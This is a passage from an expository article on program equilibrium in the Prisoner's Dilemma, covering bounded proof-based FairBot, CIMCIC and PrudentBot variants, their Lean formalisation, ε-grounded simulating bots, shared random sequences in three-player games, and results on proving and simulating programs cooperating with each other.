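The allowance accommodates opponents with enormous limits. Suppose a FairBot with a limit of 1,000 characters meets one whose limit is a number with 5,000 digits and no shorter description. Merely stating that this opponent cooperates would take more than 1,000 characters. But the opponent's text also contains that number, and the allowance grows with the length of the text.

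If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of 7ℓ² characters for an opponent whose text has ℓ characters is large enough for Critch's theorem. Suppose FairBot A has a limit of one million characters, FairBot B has a limit of one billion, and each program is 300 characters long. The allowance is 7 × 300² = 630,000 characters, so A searches proofs of up to 1,630,000 characters and B searches proofs of up to 1,000,630,000.

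A cannot repeat B's search, which covers proofs about 600 times longer than any A can check. Instead, A can use a general statement, that A and B cooperate whenever both limits are large enough, and apply it to the limits of one million and one billion. In binary these numbers have 20 and 30 digits, and by Critch's accounting, inserting them adds about 70 characters to the proof. If both limits are above r, the proof is short enough for both programs to find, and each player gets 3.

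If A's limit is below r, the theorem guarantees nothing. If A's search fails, A defects. B then defects too, because no sound system can prove that A cooperates when it doesn't.

FairBot(k) tolerates any difference that leaves the other program's cooperation provable within the length limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this rewarding "legible" cooperation. FairBot(k) defects against a program that would cooperate but whose code is too complicated to analyse within the limit.

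### The cost of finding a proof

For simplicity, Critch and colleagues let their programs search for a proof by going through all possible texts in alphabetical order. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of length 100, and a proof of cooperation would surely be much longer than that. Oesterheld had already noted that the search might require too much computation to be practical.

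Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on the details of both programs, so the programmers would need to know roughly what to expect. Critch and colleagues accept that speed trades off against flexibility. They conjecture that two FairBots with a cleverer search could run and cooperate on an ordinary home computer, but leave open how much the two implementations could then differ.

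In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues still described the search as computationally impractical, and they proved what the programs do instead of running them. It is also not known how large k has to be. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

### CIMCIC

Critch and colleagues also introduced CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

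```
if a proof of at most k characters shows that
"if I cooperate with the other program, it cooperates with me"
    cooperate
else
    defect
```

FairBot has to prove that the other program cooperates, while CIMCIC only has to prove that the other program cooperates if CIMCIC does. This conditional is a weaker claim, since any proof that the other program cooperates with CIMCIC can be turned into a proof of the conditional by adding a few characters. CIMCIC is still unexploitable, because when it cooperates, it has proved the conditional and the condition is true, so the other program cooperates too.

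A proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove the conditional, because the condition would then be false. But finding that proof would make CIMCIC cooperate, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no proof of CIMCIC's defection short enough for CIMCIC to use. When CIMCIC defects, as it does against DefectBot, it does so only because its search for a proof of the conditional fails.

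For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot. The bounded Löb theorem applies because a short proof that both programs cooperate would supply the proof each one searches for. Exact copies with the same limit hardly need the theorem, because the conditional has the form "if p, then p". CIMCIC's weaker requirement could matter more against a program that runs CIMCIC and copies its action.

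### Surprising match-ups

The mirror FairBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two mirror FairBots defect against each other, although the program looks nicer than FairBot. It never exploits an opponent, because it defects only against programs that defect. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty members, about 95% expected two FairBots to defect.

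A short limit also affects the two programs differently. With a limit of 10 characters, the mirror FairBot cannot prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and gets 1. FairBot can fail to cooperate if its limit is too short, but it never gets 0.

DIMCID is meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues stated as an easy example that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved this wrong. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because the "if" part would be false, and DIMCID would then defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against every program when k is large, like DefectBot. This also settles one of the open problems from 2022, because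 FairBot must defect against DIMCID.

Programs can cooperate by proof even when the other program's action is uncertain. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. Two copies with q = 0.9 and a large k both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent. Each player gets 2.8 on average.

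### Is there a bounded PrudentBot?

PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, was harder to adapt. Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that looks for both proofs within k characters. It is still unknown whether this version cooperates with the programs it was designed to cooperate with.

FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof fails, and PrudentBot has to prove this failure within k characters. For any particular k, the system can prove it by checking every candidate proof, but the resulting proof is far too long.

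Some proof searches fail, but no proof within the same length limit shows that they do. One example is a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would then be false, so the search must fail and the program defects. Any proof that it defects must be longer than k characters, because the search would have found a shorter one.

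Duclaux and colleagues connect PrudentBot's case to an open question about the length of consistency proofs. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. The shortest proof of Con(n) must have at least n^c characters for some positive constant c, but nobody seems to know whether Con(n) has a proof of about n characters. It does if PrudentBot's second proof fits within k characters.

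The table gives both possibilities for large k, with PrudentBot's payoff first.

| Opponent | The proof of failure does not fit | The proof of failure fits |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| CIMCIC | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Mirror FairBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The original PrudentBot avoids this problem by running the DefectBot test in PA+1. A bounded program could presumably do the same, and the proof it would need in PA+1 looks short. It would differ from the program in the table, which runs both searches in a single system.

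The outcome when CIMCIC plays the mirror FairBot also remains an open question. Both may cooperate, both may defect, or CIMCIC may defect while the mirror FairBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the outcome again depends on how long proofs of failure are.

### Machine-checked proofs

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, as the gap in Critch's proof and the mistake about DIMCID show, and checking them in Lean guards against such errors. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper by five of the six people who wrote the later paper by Duclaux and colleagues, presents nine programs in Lean, with machine-checked proofs of how they act towards each other. Levine cites it as verifying cooperation by Löb's theorem, and notes that its version of Critch's theorem uses a specially designed proof calculus.

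Critch and colleagues had left the proof system open and assumed that it was efficient enough, and in particular that E(n) is proportional to n. In the later paper, Duclaux and colleagues used a standard system, PA with two added symbols for the actions, and proved a weaker bound on E(n), a polynomial of degree 16. This is still sufficient, because the argument only applies E to proofs that are very short compared with k. The proof of the bound takes up about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean.

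Language models wrote most of those lines, but Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so the results are no less reliable. A reader still has to trust Lean with its three standard axioms, an existing library of mathematical logic, and ten definitions that specify what counts as a program, a proof and the length of a proof. Lean does not detect whether a definition fails to capture the intended concept.

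With those in place, the theorem that two FairBots cooperate for all sufficiently large k needs no unproved assumption about efficiency. The checked match-ups give both programs the same limit, so they do not include Critch's result for different limits. Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairs when each program is also paired with itself, and settled the outcome for 69 pairs. For the other nine, they proved what the outcome is if the relevant proof fits within k and what it is if the proof does not fit.

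## Cooperation by simulating the other program (2018–2025)

Proving how a program will act means searching through possible proofs, and the search fails when the code is too complicated. Running the program is often easier. A program could simply run its opponent and copy the result:

```
run the other program on my text
do what it does
```

Simulating the other program works well if only one program does it, as in Howard's example of a fast computer that simulates a slower one. The other player then does best by submitting a program that cooperates.

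If both players submit the copying program, neither program ever acts. Player 1's program runs Player 2's program, which starts a new run of Player 1's program, and so on without end, with each run waiting for the result of the next. If a program that never halts counts as defecting, each player gets 1.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program occasionally cooperate without looking at its opponent. He called it the ε-grounded FairBot:

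```
with probability ε
    cooperate
otherwise
    run the other program on my text
    do what it does
```

### Why two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Player 1's program cooperates outright one time in twenty and otherwise runs Player 2's program, which also cooperates outright one time in twenty and otherwise runs Player 1's program. The chance that this chain of simulations continues beyond n runs is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 runs and 0.6% for 100. This chance approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

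The chain can only end with a run that cooperates outright. The run that started that one copies its action, and so on back to the program in the actual game. Both programs therefore cooperate with certainty, and each player gets 3. As with the proof-based FairBot, the outcome depends on which action the program treats as special. Two programs that defected outright with probability ε, and otherwise copied each other, would always defect.

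The chain has an average length of m runs. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another, which begins a chain that also averages m runs. So m = 1 + (1 − ε)m, which gives m = 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, each player's program needs 20 runs on average, 19 of them simulations.

The two programs can use different values of ε. Oesterheld notes that only one value has to be above zero, because the chain of simulations alternates between the programs and either one can end it. The plain copying program therefore cooperates with an ε-grounded FairBot. The copying program also loses nothing to DefectBot, so each player would prefer that only the other's program sometimes cooperate without simulating. But if both players submit the copying program, neither program halts.

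### How large ε can be

The ε-grounded FairBot simulates its opponent on the same input the opponent receives in the game, so an opponent that cooperates with probability p in the game also cooperates with probability p in the simulation. The opponent's code affects the result only through p, however complicated the code is.

The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Its opponent keeps 1 whenever it defects and receives G whenever the FairBot cooperates, so the opponent's average payoff is

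(1 − p) + G(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + Gε + p(G(1 − ε) − 1).

An opponent that always defects has p = 0 and gets 1 + Gε, while one that always cooperates has p = 1 and gets G. The payoff is linear in p, so no mixture of cooperation and defection beats both. Cooperation is a best response if G ≥ 1 + Gε, or equivalently if ε ≤ 1 − 1/G.

In the running example, G = 3 and the limit is 2/3. Any two ε-grounded FairBots within this limit form a program equilibrium if at least one ε is above zero. With ε = 0.05, a player who switches to DefectBot gets 1.15 instead of 3.

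The limit on ε is tighter when there is less to gain from cooperation. If G is 1.1, ε can be at most 1/11, so two such FairBots with the same ε need at least 11 runs each on average.

### The loss to DefectBot and the cost of avoiding it

Against DefectBot, the FairBot gets 0 when it cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − ε. It loses ε compared with mutual defection, and DefectBot gains 3ε. The ε-grounded FairBot is therefore exploitable, unlike the proof-based one. But against an opponent that cooperates with probability p, it averages 1 − ε + p(2 + ε), so no opponent can push its average below 1 − ε.

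A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain longer when two FairBots meet.

| ε | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff | Average runs when two FairBots meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.003 | 1,000 |

Halving the loss doubles the number of runs, so the smallest possible ε is not the best choice if points are deducted for computing. Suppose each run deducts 0.001 points, and half of all opponents are DefectBots while the others are ε-grounded FairBots. The part of the average total loss that depends on ε is then about 0.5ε + 0.0005/ε, which is lowest when ε is about 0.03.

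*A failed solution to open-source game theory* also lists long running times among the program's problems. In a podcast interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) objects that the long chain of simulations seems wasteful, since a proof of cooperation does not get longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld largely agrees, but suggests that a compiler, the software that prepares a program for running, could recognise that both programs just copy each other until one cooperates outright. It could then skip the chain and output "cooperate". This would require analysing the other program's code, though much less thoroughly than a general search for proofs.

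### What may differ, and what the other program must do

The ε-grounded FairBot responds only to what its opponent does, so renaming a variable in the opponent's code or translating all of the code into another language makes no difference. The opponent can even decide by a different method, such as searching for proofs. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation can also handle a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything.

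Small differences in behaviour have small effects. If ε = 0.05 and the opponent cooperates 95% of the time, the FairBot cooperates 95.25% of the time, and both players get about 2.9 points. Each percentage point of defection lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.0185 points, so the opponent still does best by cooperating fully.

This tolerance cannot make an intolerant opponent cooperate. The copy-only program defects because the FairBot's text differs from its own. The FairBot then gets 1 − ε, as it does against DefectBot.

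The FairBot must also be able to run the other program, and the run must finish. If an opponent loops forever whenever it meets the FairBot, and failing to halt counts as defecting, the opponent gets 1 + 3ε, no more than DefectBot gets. Cooper and colleagues instead leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and compare only programs that halt against each other.

The other program must also be unable to distinguish a simulation from the actual game. This is true by definition in a program game, where a program's action depends only on its input and its random numbers. A real program might detect that it is being simulated, for example by inspecting the computer's memory. It could then cooperate in the simulation, defect in the game and get a payoff of 4.

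### Cooperation with CooperateBot

Like the proof-based FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and so gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that this is not necessarily a mistake, because the author of a CooperateBot may have had a reason for submitting it.

In his example, a player chooses at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot. The second runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies what the opponent does, the third runs the opponent against the second, and so on. Suppose the player starts at the first program and stops at each one with probability 0.05, otherwise moving to the next.

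An opponent that defects only against CooperateBot gains 1 point in 5% of games, or 0.05 on average. But the second program, which the player picks in 4.75% of games, responds by defecting. The opponent then gets 0 instead of 3 and loses about 0.14 on average, so it does better against this player by cooperating with CooperateBot.

This argument depends on who wrote the opponent, and it gives no reason to cooperate with a program whose author did not understand the game. Oesterheld suggested that the FairBot could first check for opponents that never read the other program's text and defect against them, but he considered this a trick and not a real solution. Ideally, the FairBot would find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the FairBot defected. Filan noted that it is unclear what to simulate to find this out, because a version of the FairBot that defects would be a different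 program.

### Strategies from repeated games

Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program game, the innermost run corresponds to the first round. The program in the actual game corresponds to the last round, which is the only one that determines the payoffs.

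The matching repeated game ends after each round with probability ε, so it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. Against tit for tat, DefectBot gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an average total of 3 + 1/ε. Multiplying this by ε gives 1 + 3ε, which equals DefectBot's payoff against the ε-grounded FairBot.

The same construction turns other repeated-game strategies into programs, which Oesterheld calls ε-grounded πBots. Defining a πBot means choosing what it does when it acts without simulating its opponent, and a rule π for responding to the opponent's simulated action. The program inherits properties of the repeated-game strategy, including how exploitable it is.

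A πBot can respond only to its opponent's last action, so it can't use win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. It also can't use grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent has defected.

The restriction prevents πBots from reaching some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. One example is the equilibrium in which Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates half the time, for payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. Player 1's πBot runs Player 2's program once, and the result is either cooperation or defection. Both results are normal in this equilibrium, so the πBot must cooperate after either one. Player 2 can then switch to DefectBot and get 4.

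### Runaway recursion with three players

With three players, a program might naturally run both of the others. Each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, for an average of 2 − 2ε new runs. With ε = 0.05 the average is 1.9, so the tenth level alone would average about 600 runs.

Most of these games never finish. Let h be the probability that a run and everything it starts will halt. A run halts if it acts outright or if both of the runs it starts halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that h is at most ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, at least 94% of runs go on forever. Raising ε to 1/2 would guarantee halting, but the program would then ignore the other players half the time.

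One simulation is sometimes enough for cooperation. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 3, while a single defector gets 4. Suppose each program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of the other two, chosen at random, and copies its action.

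Suppose Player 1 switches to DefectBot, and let d be the probability that each of the other two players defects. Player 2's program picks Player 1, who always defects, with probability (1 − ε)/2. It picks Player 3, who defects with probability d, with the same probability. So d = (1 − ε)/2 + d(1 − ε)/2, which gives d = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Player 1 gains 1 by defecting but loses 2d on average, because each of the others withholds 1 point with probability d. Player 1 therefore does not benefit from switching if ε is at most 1/3. With ε = 0.05, switching lowers its expected payoff from 3 to about 2.2.

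The method works here because a defection punishes everyone, so the programs never need to know who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, the programs do need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3 points, or defect and take 8 points for themselves. Player 1 can move 3 points from either of them to the other.

A player who defects keeps 8 but gives up its own share of 3, for a net gain of 5. To deter this, the other potential defector must also defect, which takes 3 from the first defector, and Player 1 must take away another 3. But if Player 1's program runs only Player 2's program and the result is defection, it can't determine whether Player 2 defected first or was punishing Player 3, and therefore whose points to take.

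### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve the recursion problem by making all the simulations stop together. Each program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts without simulating anything. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, removing one number from the front, then two, and so on until the first remaining number is below ε.

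Suppose ε = 0.2 and the sequence begins 0.71, 0.35, 0.88, 0.12. The fourth number is the first below 0.2, so the programs simulate three earlier steps before they act.

| Step | Sequence the programs receive | Actions they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12, … | None |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.12, … | Step 1 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.88, 0.12, … | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 (the actual game) | 0.71, 0.35, 0.88, 0.12, … | Steps 1 to 3 |

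Every simulation is at an earlier step than the program that started it, so the process always ends. A program cannot detect whether another program has removed numbers from its sequence, so it cannot determine whether it is at the last step. This matches a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The programs now have access to the whole history, so they can use grim trigger and similar strategies.

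A direct implementation would still repeat many simulations. With three programs and ten earlier steps, each program would cause more than a million runs, but only 30 of them would be different, one for each program at each step. If the programs store and reuse the results, the average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

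Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs when the programs share random numbers. If the players can reach a combination of payoffs, possibly by coordinating their random choices, and it gives each player strictly more than the others can hold that player down to, then some equilibrium of these programs gives exactly those payoffs when ε is small enough.

The programs also have private random numbers, and a program that used them might act differently in a simulation than in the real game. Cooper and colleagues therefore let programs detect when a simulated program uses its private numbers, and punish it. Filan pointed out that this rule seems hard to agree on, since authors might reasonably consider their private random numbers their own business.

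The scheme tolerates some differences in ε. If one program uses a slightly smaller value than the others, they all still halt, although the scheme no longer matches a repeated game. But the programs must use the same source of random numbers. Otherwise, each simulates a different history, and their actions in the real game may not fit together. Oesterheld's interview with Filan describes this need for coordination as a drawback that the original two-player program does not have.

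The players could create a shared sequence themselves. Each would put a random string of bits in its program, and all the programs would combine the strings in the same way to generate the sequence. If one player picks its string uniformly at random, the others cannot influence the result. But finite strings can produce only a limited number of sequences, so there is a highest possible step. A program that detected it had reached this step could safely defect, because no simulation could look back at it. Cooper and colleagues hope this weakness would be very hard to exploit when the strings are long, but they leave this to future work.

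### Three pirates

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the scheme with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by running off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split.

| What the pirates do | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 10 each |
| One defects and two cooperate | 14 for the defector, 0 for the others |
| One defects, one hires a lawyer and one cooperates | 14 for the defector, 0 for the others |
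| Two hire lawyers, whatever the third does | 9 each |

A defector gains 4 if nobody responds and loses 1 if both of the others hire lawyers. One lawyer is not enough, so the other two have to respond together.

Suppose each pirate submits a program that cooperates if everyone cooperated at all earlier steps, and otherwise hires a lawyer. If Pirate 1 submits DefectBot instead, it defects from step 1. With probability ε, step 1 is the actual game. There are then no earlier steps, so the others cooperate and Pirate 1 gets 14. Otherwise, the other two respond to the defection by hiring lawyers, and Pirate 1 gets 9. Pirate 1's average payoff is 14ε + 9(1 − ε) = 9 + 5ε, which is at most 10 if ε is at most 1/5. With ε = 0.05, the average is 9.25.

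Waiting until a later step to defect does not help, because each step a program reaches has the same probability ε of being the last. A first defection at any step gains 4 with probability ε and loses 1 with probability 1 − ε. Three such programs are therefore an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/5, and each pirate gets 10.

### What is out of reach without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own private sequence, which it shortens and passes to its simulations as before, the programs still halt, but they look back at different histories. One pirate may see a defection and hire a lawyer while another sees only cooperation.

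Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that reads the number immediately after the first one below ε, defects if that number is below 3/4, and otherwise cooperates. Removing numbers from the front of the sequence leaves this number unchanged, so in Pirate 2's simulations, Pirate 1's program either defects at every step or never defects. Pirate 2 therefore sees a defection with probability at most 3/4. The same is true of Pirate 3, independently.

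Even if Pirates 2 and 3 each hire a lawyer when they see the defection, which happens with probability 3/4, they both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then gets 9. The rest of the time, Pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4 and averages 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13. Its overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 it gets by cooperating. If the others defect instead of hiring lawyers, Pirate 1 still averages about 10.66, because under these rules it gets 14 when it and the others all defect. Mixing the two responses is no better.

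Cooper and colleagues show that, without shared random numbers, programs that learn about their opponents only by running them cannot produce an equilibrium in which all three pirates are certain to cooperate. The result does not cover programs that pass a text-comparing program to an opponent as input, since the response could reveal details of the opponent's text. It also does not cover programs that punish others by looping forever.

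Their proof uses the depth of a program's simulations, meaning how many runs are nested inside one another. If Pirate 1's program defects whenever its simulations would reach a certain depth, the other programs can detect this only if their simulations go at least one level deeper. Let d be the greatest depth that Pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. To deter defection at depth d, Pirate 2's program must reach depth d + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But Pirate 2 could also defect at depth d + 1, so Pirate 1's program would have to reach depth d + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of d.

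Tennenholtz's programs can make the pirates cooperate without shared random numbers because they compare texts. All the programs read the same texts, so they detect a deviation together. Simulation tolerates far more variation in how a program is written, but in this game it supports fewer equilibria than text comparison.

The problem does not arise when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoffs, whatever the others do. Average payoffs then depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on whether players coordinate their actions. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that does not require shared random numbers. It covers all outcomes that players can reach by randomising independently and that give each player strictly more than its guaranteed payoff.

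The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games, so the unequal outcome that the original πBots could not reach is now possible. Player 2's program can cooperate at odd steps and defect at even ones. Player 1's program can then identify a defection at an odd step as a deviation and punish it. If each program also defects after the other deviates, Player 1 gets about 1.5 and Player 2 about 3.5 when ε is small.

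The game in which Player 1 moves points between the other two players is another example. Each program can now check who defected first. Player 2 or 3 would gain 5 points by defecting but lose 6(1 − ε), so neither has a reason to defect if ε is below 1/6.

In other games, running the opponent more than once can help. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a player who can keep $3 or send it to a second player. Sending doubles the money to $6, and the second player can keep it all or return $4. Suppose the second player submits a program that always returns $4. The first player's program runs that program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both runs return $4.

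If the second player switches to a program that keeps everything with probability q, both simulations look fair with probability (1 − q)². The second player then gets an average of (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is highest at q = 0. With a single simulation, the average would be (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars, and the second player could raise its average from $2 to $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time.

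The first player's program can run its opponent twice here because the opponent never runs anything. If both programs did this, the number of runs would grow out of control, as it does with three players. Cooper and colleagues sketch a more general program that samples each step several times up to a certain point and only once after that. Every simulation is at an earlier step than the program that starts it. They leave open which equilibria such programs can reach without shared random numbers.

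## Whether proving and simulating programs cooperate with each other (2022)

Programs that search for proofs cooperate with each other, and so do programs that simulate. But two players who write their programs independently may well choose different methods. If a FairBot and an ε-grounded FairBot defected against each other, players would have to guess each other's method to cooperate. The copy-only program has a more severe form of this weakness, because its players have to guess each other's exact text.

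In November 2022, Oesterheld showed that the two programs do cooperate. He also showed that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a slightly modified PrudentBot and with CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and colleagues had already shown that FairBot cooperates with CIMCIC, and Barasz and colleagues had shown that it cooperates with PrudentBot. Oesterheld showed the same for the remaining pair of proof-based programs, PrudentBot and CIMCIC.

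### FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot

When the ε-grounded FairBot plays against FairBot, it usually simulates FairBot, but FairBot does not simulate its opponent. At most one simulation runs, so an endless chain of simulations cannot arise. It is less clear whether FairBot finds the proof it needs, because its opponent copies FairBot's action, and that action depends on whether FairBot finds the proof.

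Let E be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let F be "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot". The proof has four steps:

1. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. PA can verify this from FairBot's code, so it proves □E → F.
2. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, both branches lead to cooperation, so PA proves F → E.
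3. Together, these give □E → E.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, and each player gets 3.

When two FairBots play each other, both conditional statements begin with a □ because each program acts on what it can prove. Step 2 has no □ because the ε-grounded FairBot gets its opponent's action directly from the simulation.

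The proof doesn't require ε to be above zero, so it also covers the plain copying program, which never halts against its own copy but cooperates with FairBot. The random step matters only when the opponent also simulates.

### Why it resembles playing against a copy

The statement in step 3 has the same form as the one FairBot must prove when it meets an exact copy of itself. The two copies must take the same action, so a proof that the opponent cooperates is also a proof that FairBot does. Oesterheld attributes the compatibility of the proving and simulating programs to this resemblance.

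Against the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05, a program gets a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1.15 if it defects. Against a copy of itself, it would get 3 and 1. The ε-grounded FairBot thus behaves almost like a copy of whatever program it meets, even though it shares none of that program's text.

The argument for CIMCIC is even shorter because it doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC needs a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates with me", which is step 2 with CIMCIC in place of FairBot. PA can prove this from the few lines of the ε-grounded FairBot's code, so CIMCIC cooperates and its opponent copies it. If proof length is limited, CIMCIC could presumably cooperate under a lower limit than FairBot, whose search has to reach the longer proof that Löb's theorem supplies.

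### Proofs about programs that randomise

PA has no built-in notion of chance, so it is unclear what it means for PA to prove something about a program that acts randomly. Barasz and colleagues had listed probabilistic reasoning among their open problems. Critch and colleagues gave their programs a special symbol for probability to use in proofs.

Oesterheld avoids adding much to PA by treating randomness as an extra input. Each program receives an endless random string of 0s and 1s, and once the string is fixed, so is the program's behaviour. With ε = 1/32, for example, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if the first five digits are all 0, and otherwise runs its opponent. The PA proof that it cooperates with FairBot covers strings that start with five 0s, then all other strings. These results don't rely on facts about the program that are harder to prove, such as that it halts against its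 own copy with probability 1.

Statements about probabilities then become statements about how many strings have some property. Five binary digits can take 32 values, and the program defects against DefectBot for 31 of them. Proving that it defects with probability at least 0.9 only requires checking 29 of those 31, since 29/32 is about 0.906.

The four-step argument also works for some opponents that randomise. Critch and colleagues' probabilistic program cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Suppose q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. If this program cooperates 90% of the time, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 90.5% of the time, which is above the required 90%. Löb's theorem then applies as before, and each player gets about 2.8.

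### PrudentBot with a probability bar

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. A sound system therefore cannot prove that it always defects against DefectBot, as PrudentBot requires, so PrudentBot defects against it.

With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot gets 1.15 points and the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.95, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. PrudentBot's test is meant to catch opponents like CooperateBot, but here it rejects one that punishes defection 95% of the time.

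Oesterheld's repair is to replace certainty with a bar, q:

```
if PA proves that the other program cooperates with me
and PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot
    with probability at least q
    cooperate
else
    defect
```

The original PrudentBot has q = 1. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes PrudentBot's test if q is at most 1 − ε. PrudentBot's remaining condition is the same as FairBot's, and the four-step proof shows that both programs cooperate.

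With ε = 0.05, the probability of defection is 0.95. If q = 0.90, the ε-grounded FairBot passes and each player gets 3. If q = 0.99, it fails, and the payoffs are again 1.15 for PrudentBot and 0.95 for its opponent. Passing at q = 0.99 would require lowering ε to 0.01, which would make the average chain of simulations between two such FairBots five times as long.

The note is inconsistent about the boundary case, where q is exactly 1 − ε (0.95 in this example). PrudentBot defects in this case according to Proposition 10 as printed, but it cooperates according to the proposition's proof and the note's main theorem. The proof and theorem are right, because PrudentBot requires a probability of *at least* q.

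With a lower bar, PrudentBot still can't be exploited, because it requires a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It also still does not cooperate with CooperateBot, which never defects and so fails any bar above 0. If q were 0, every program would pass, and PrudentBot would act just like FairBot.

If the bar q is low, PrudentBot could still miss an opportunity to profit from defecting. An opponent that barely passes cooperates with DefectBot with probability 1 − q. If it treated a defecting PrudentBot the same way, PrudentBot would get 1 + 3(1 − q) by defecting, compared with 3 by cooperating. Defecting would be no better as long as q is at least 1/3. A bar of 1/3 would also admit every ε-grounded FairBot whose ε is within the equilibrium limit of 2/3. So there is little reason to set the bar as high as 0.99 in the running example.

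PrudentBot's second test is easier to carry out on the ε-grounded FairBot than on the proof-based one. When proof length is limited, nobody knows whether the proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot is short enough. The ε-grounded FairBot just runs DefectBot, and Oesterheld notes that PA can prove the required probability without PA+1. A PrudentBot with a bar and a large enough length limit should therefore cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, even if it turns out to defect against FairBot and copies of itself.

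The last pair is PrudentBot and CIMCIC. To cooperate, PrudentBot needs a proof in PA+1 that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot. CIMCIC cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that CIMCIC defects, and such a proof would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, so it can prove that CIMCIC defects, which meets PrudentBot's requirement. Mutual cooperation then follows by Löb's theorem.

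### The theorem and the table of match-ups

Oesterheld combines these proofs with earlier ones to get a general result. Suppose ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and q is at most 1 − ε. If each player submits any of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot with bar q, or the ε-grounded FairBot, both programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium.

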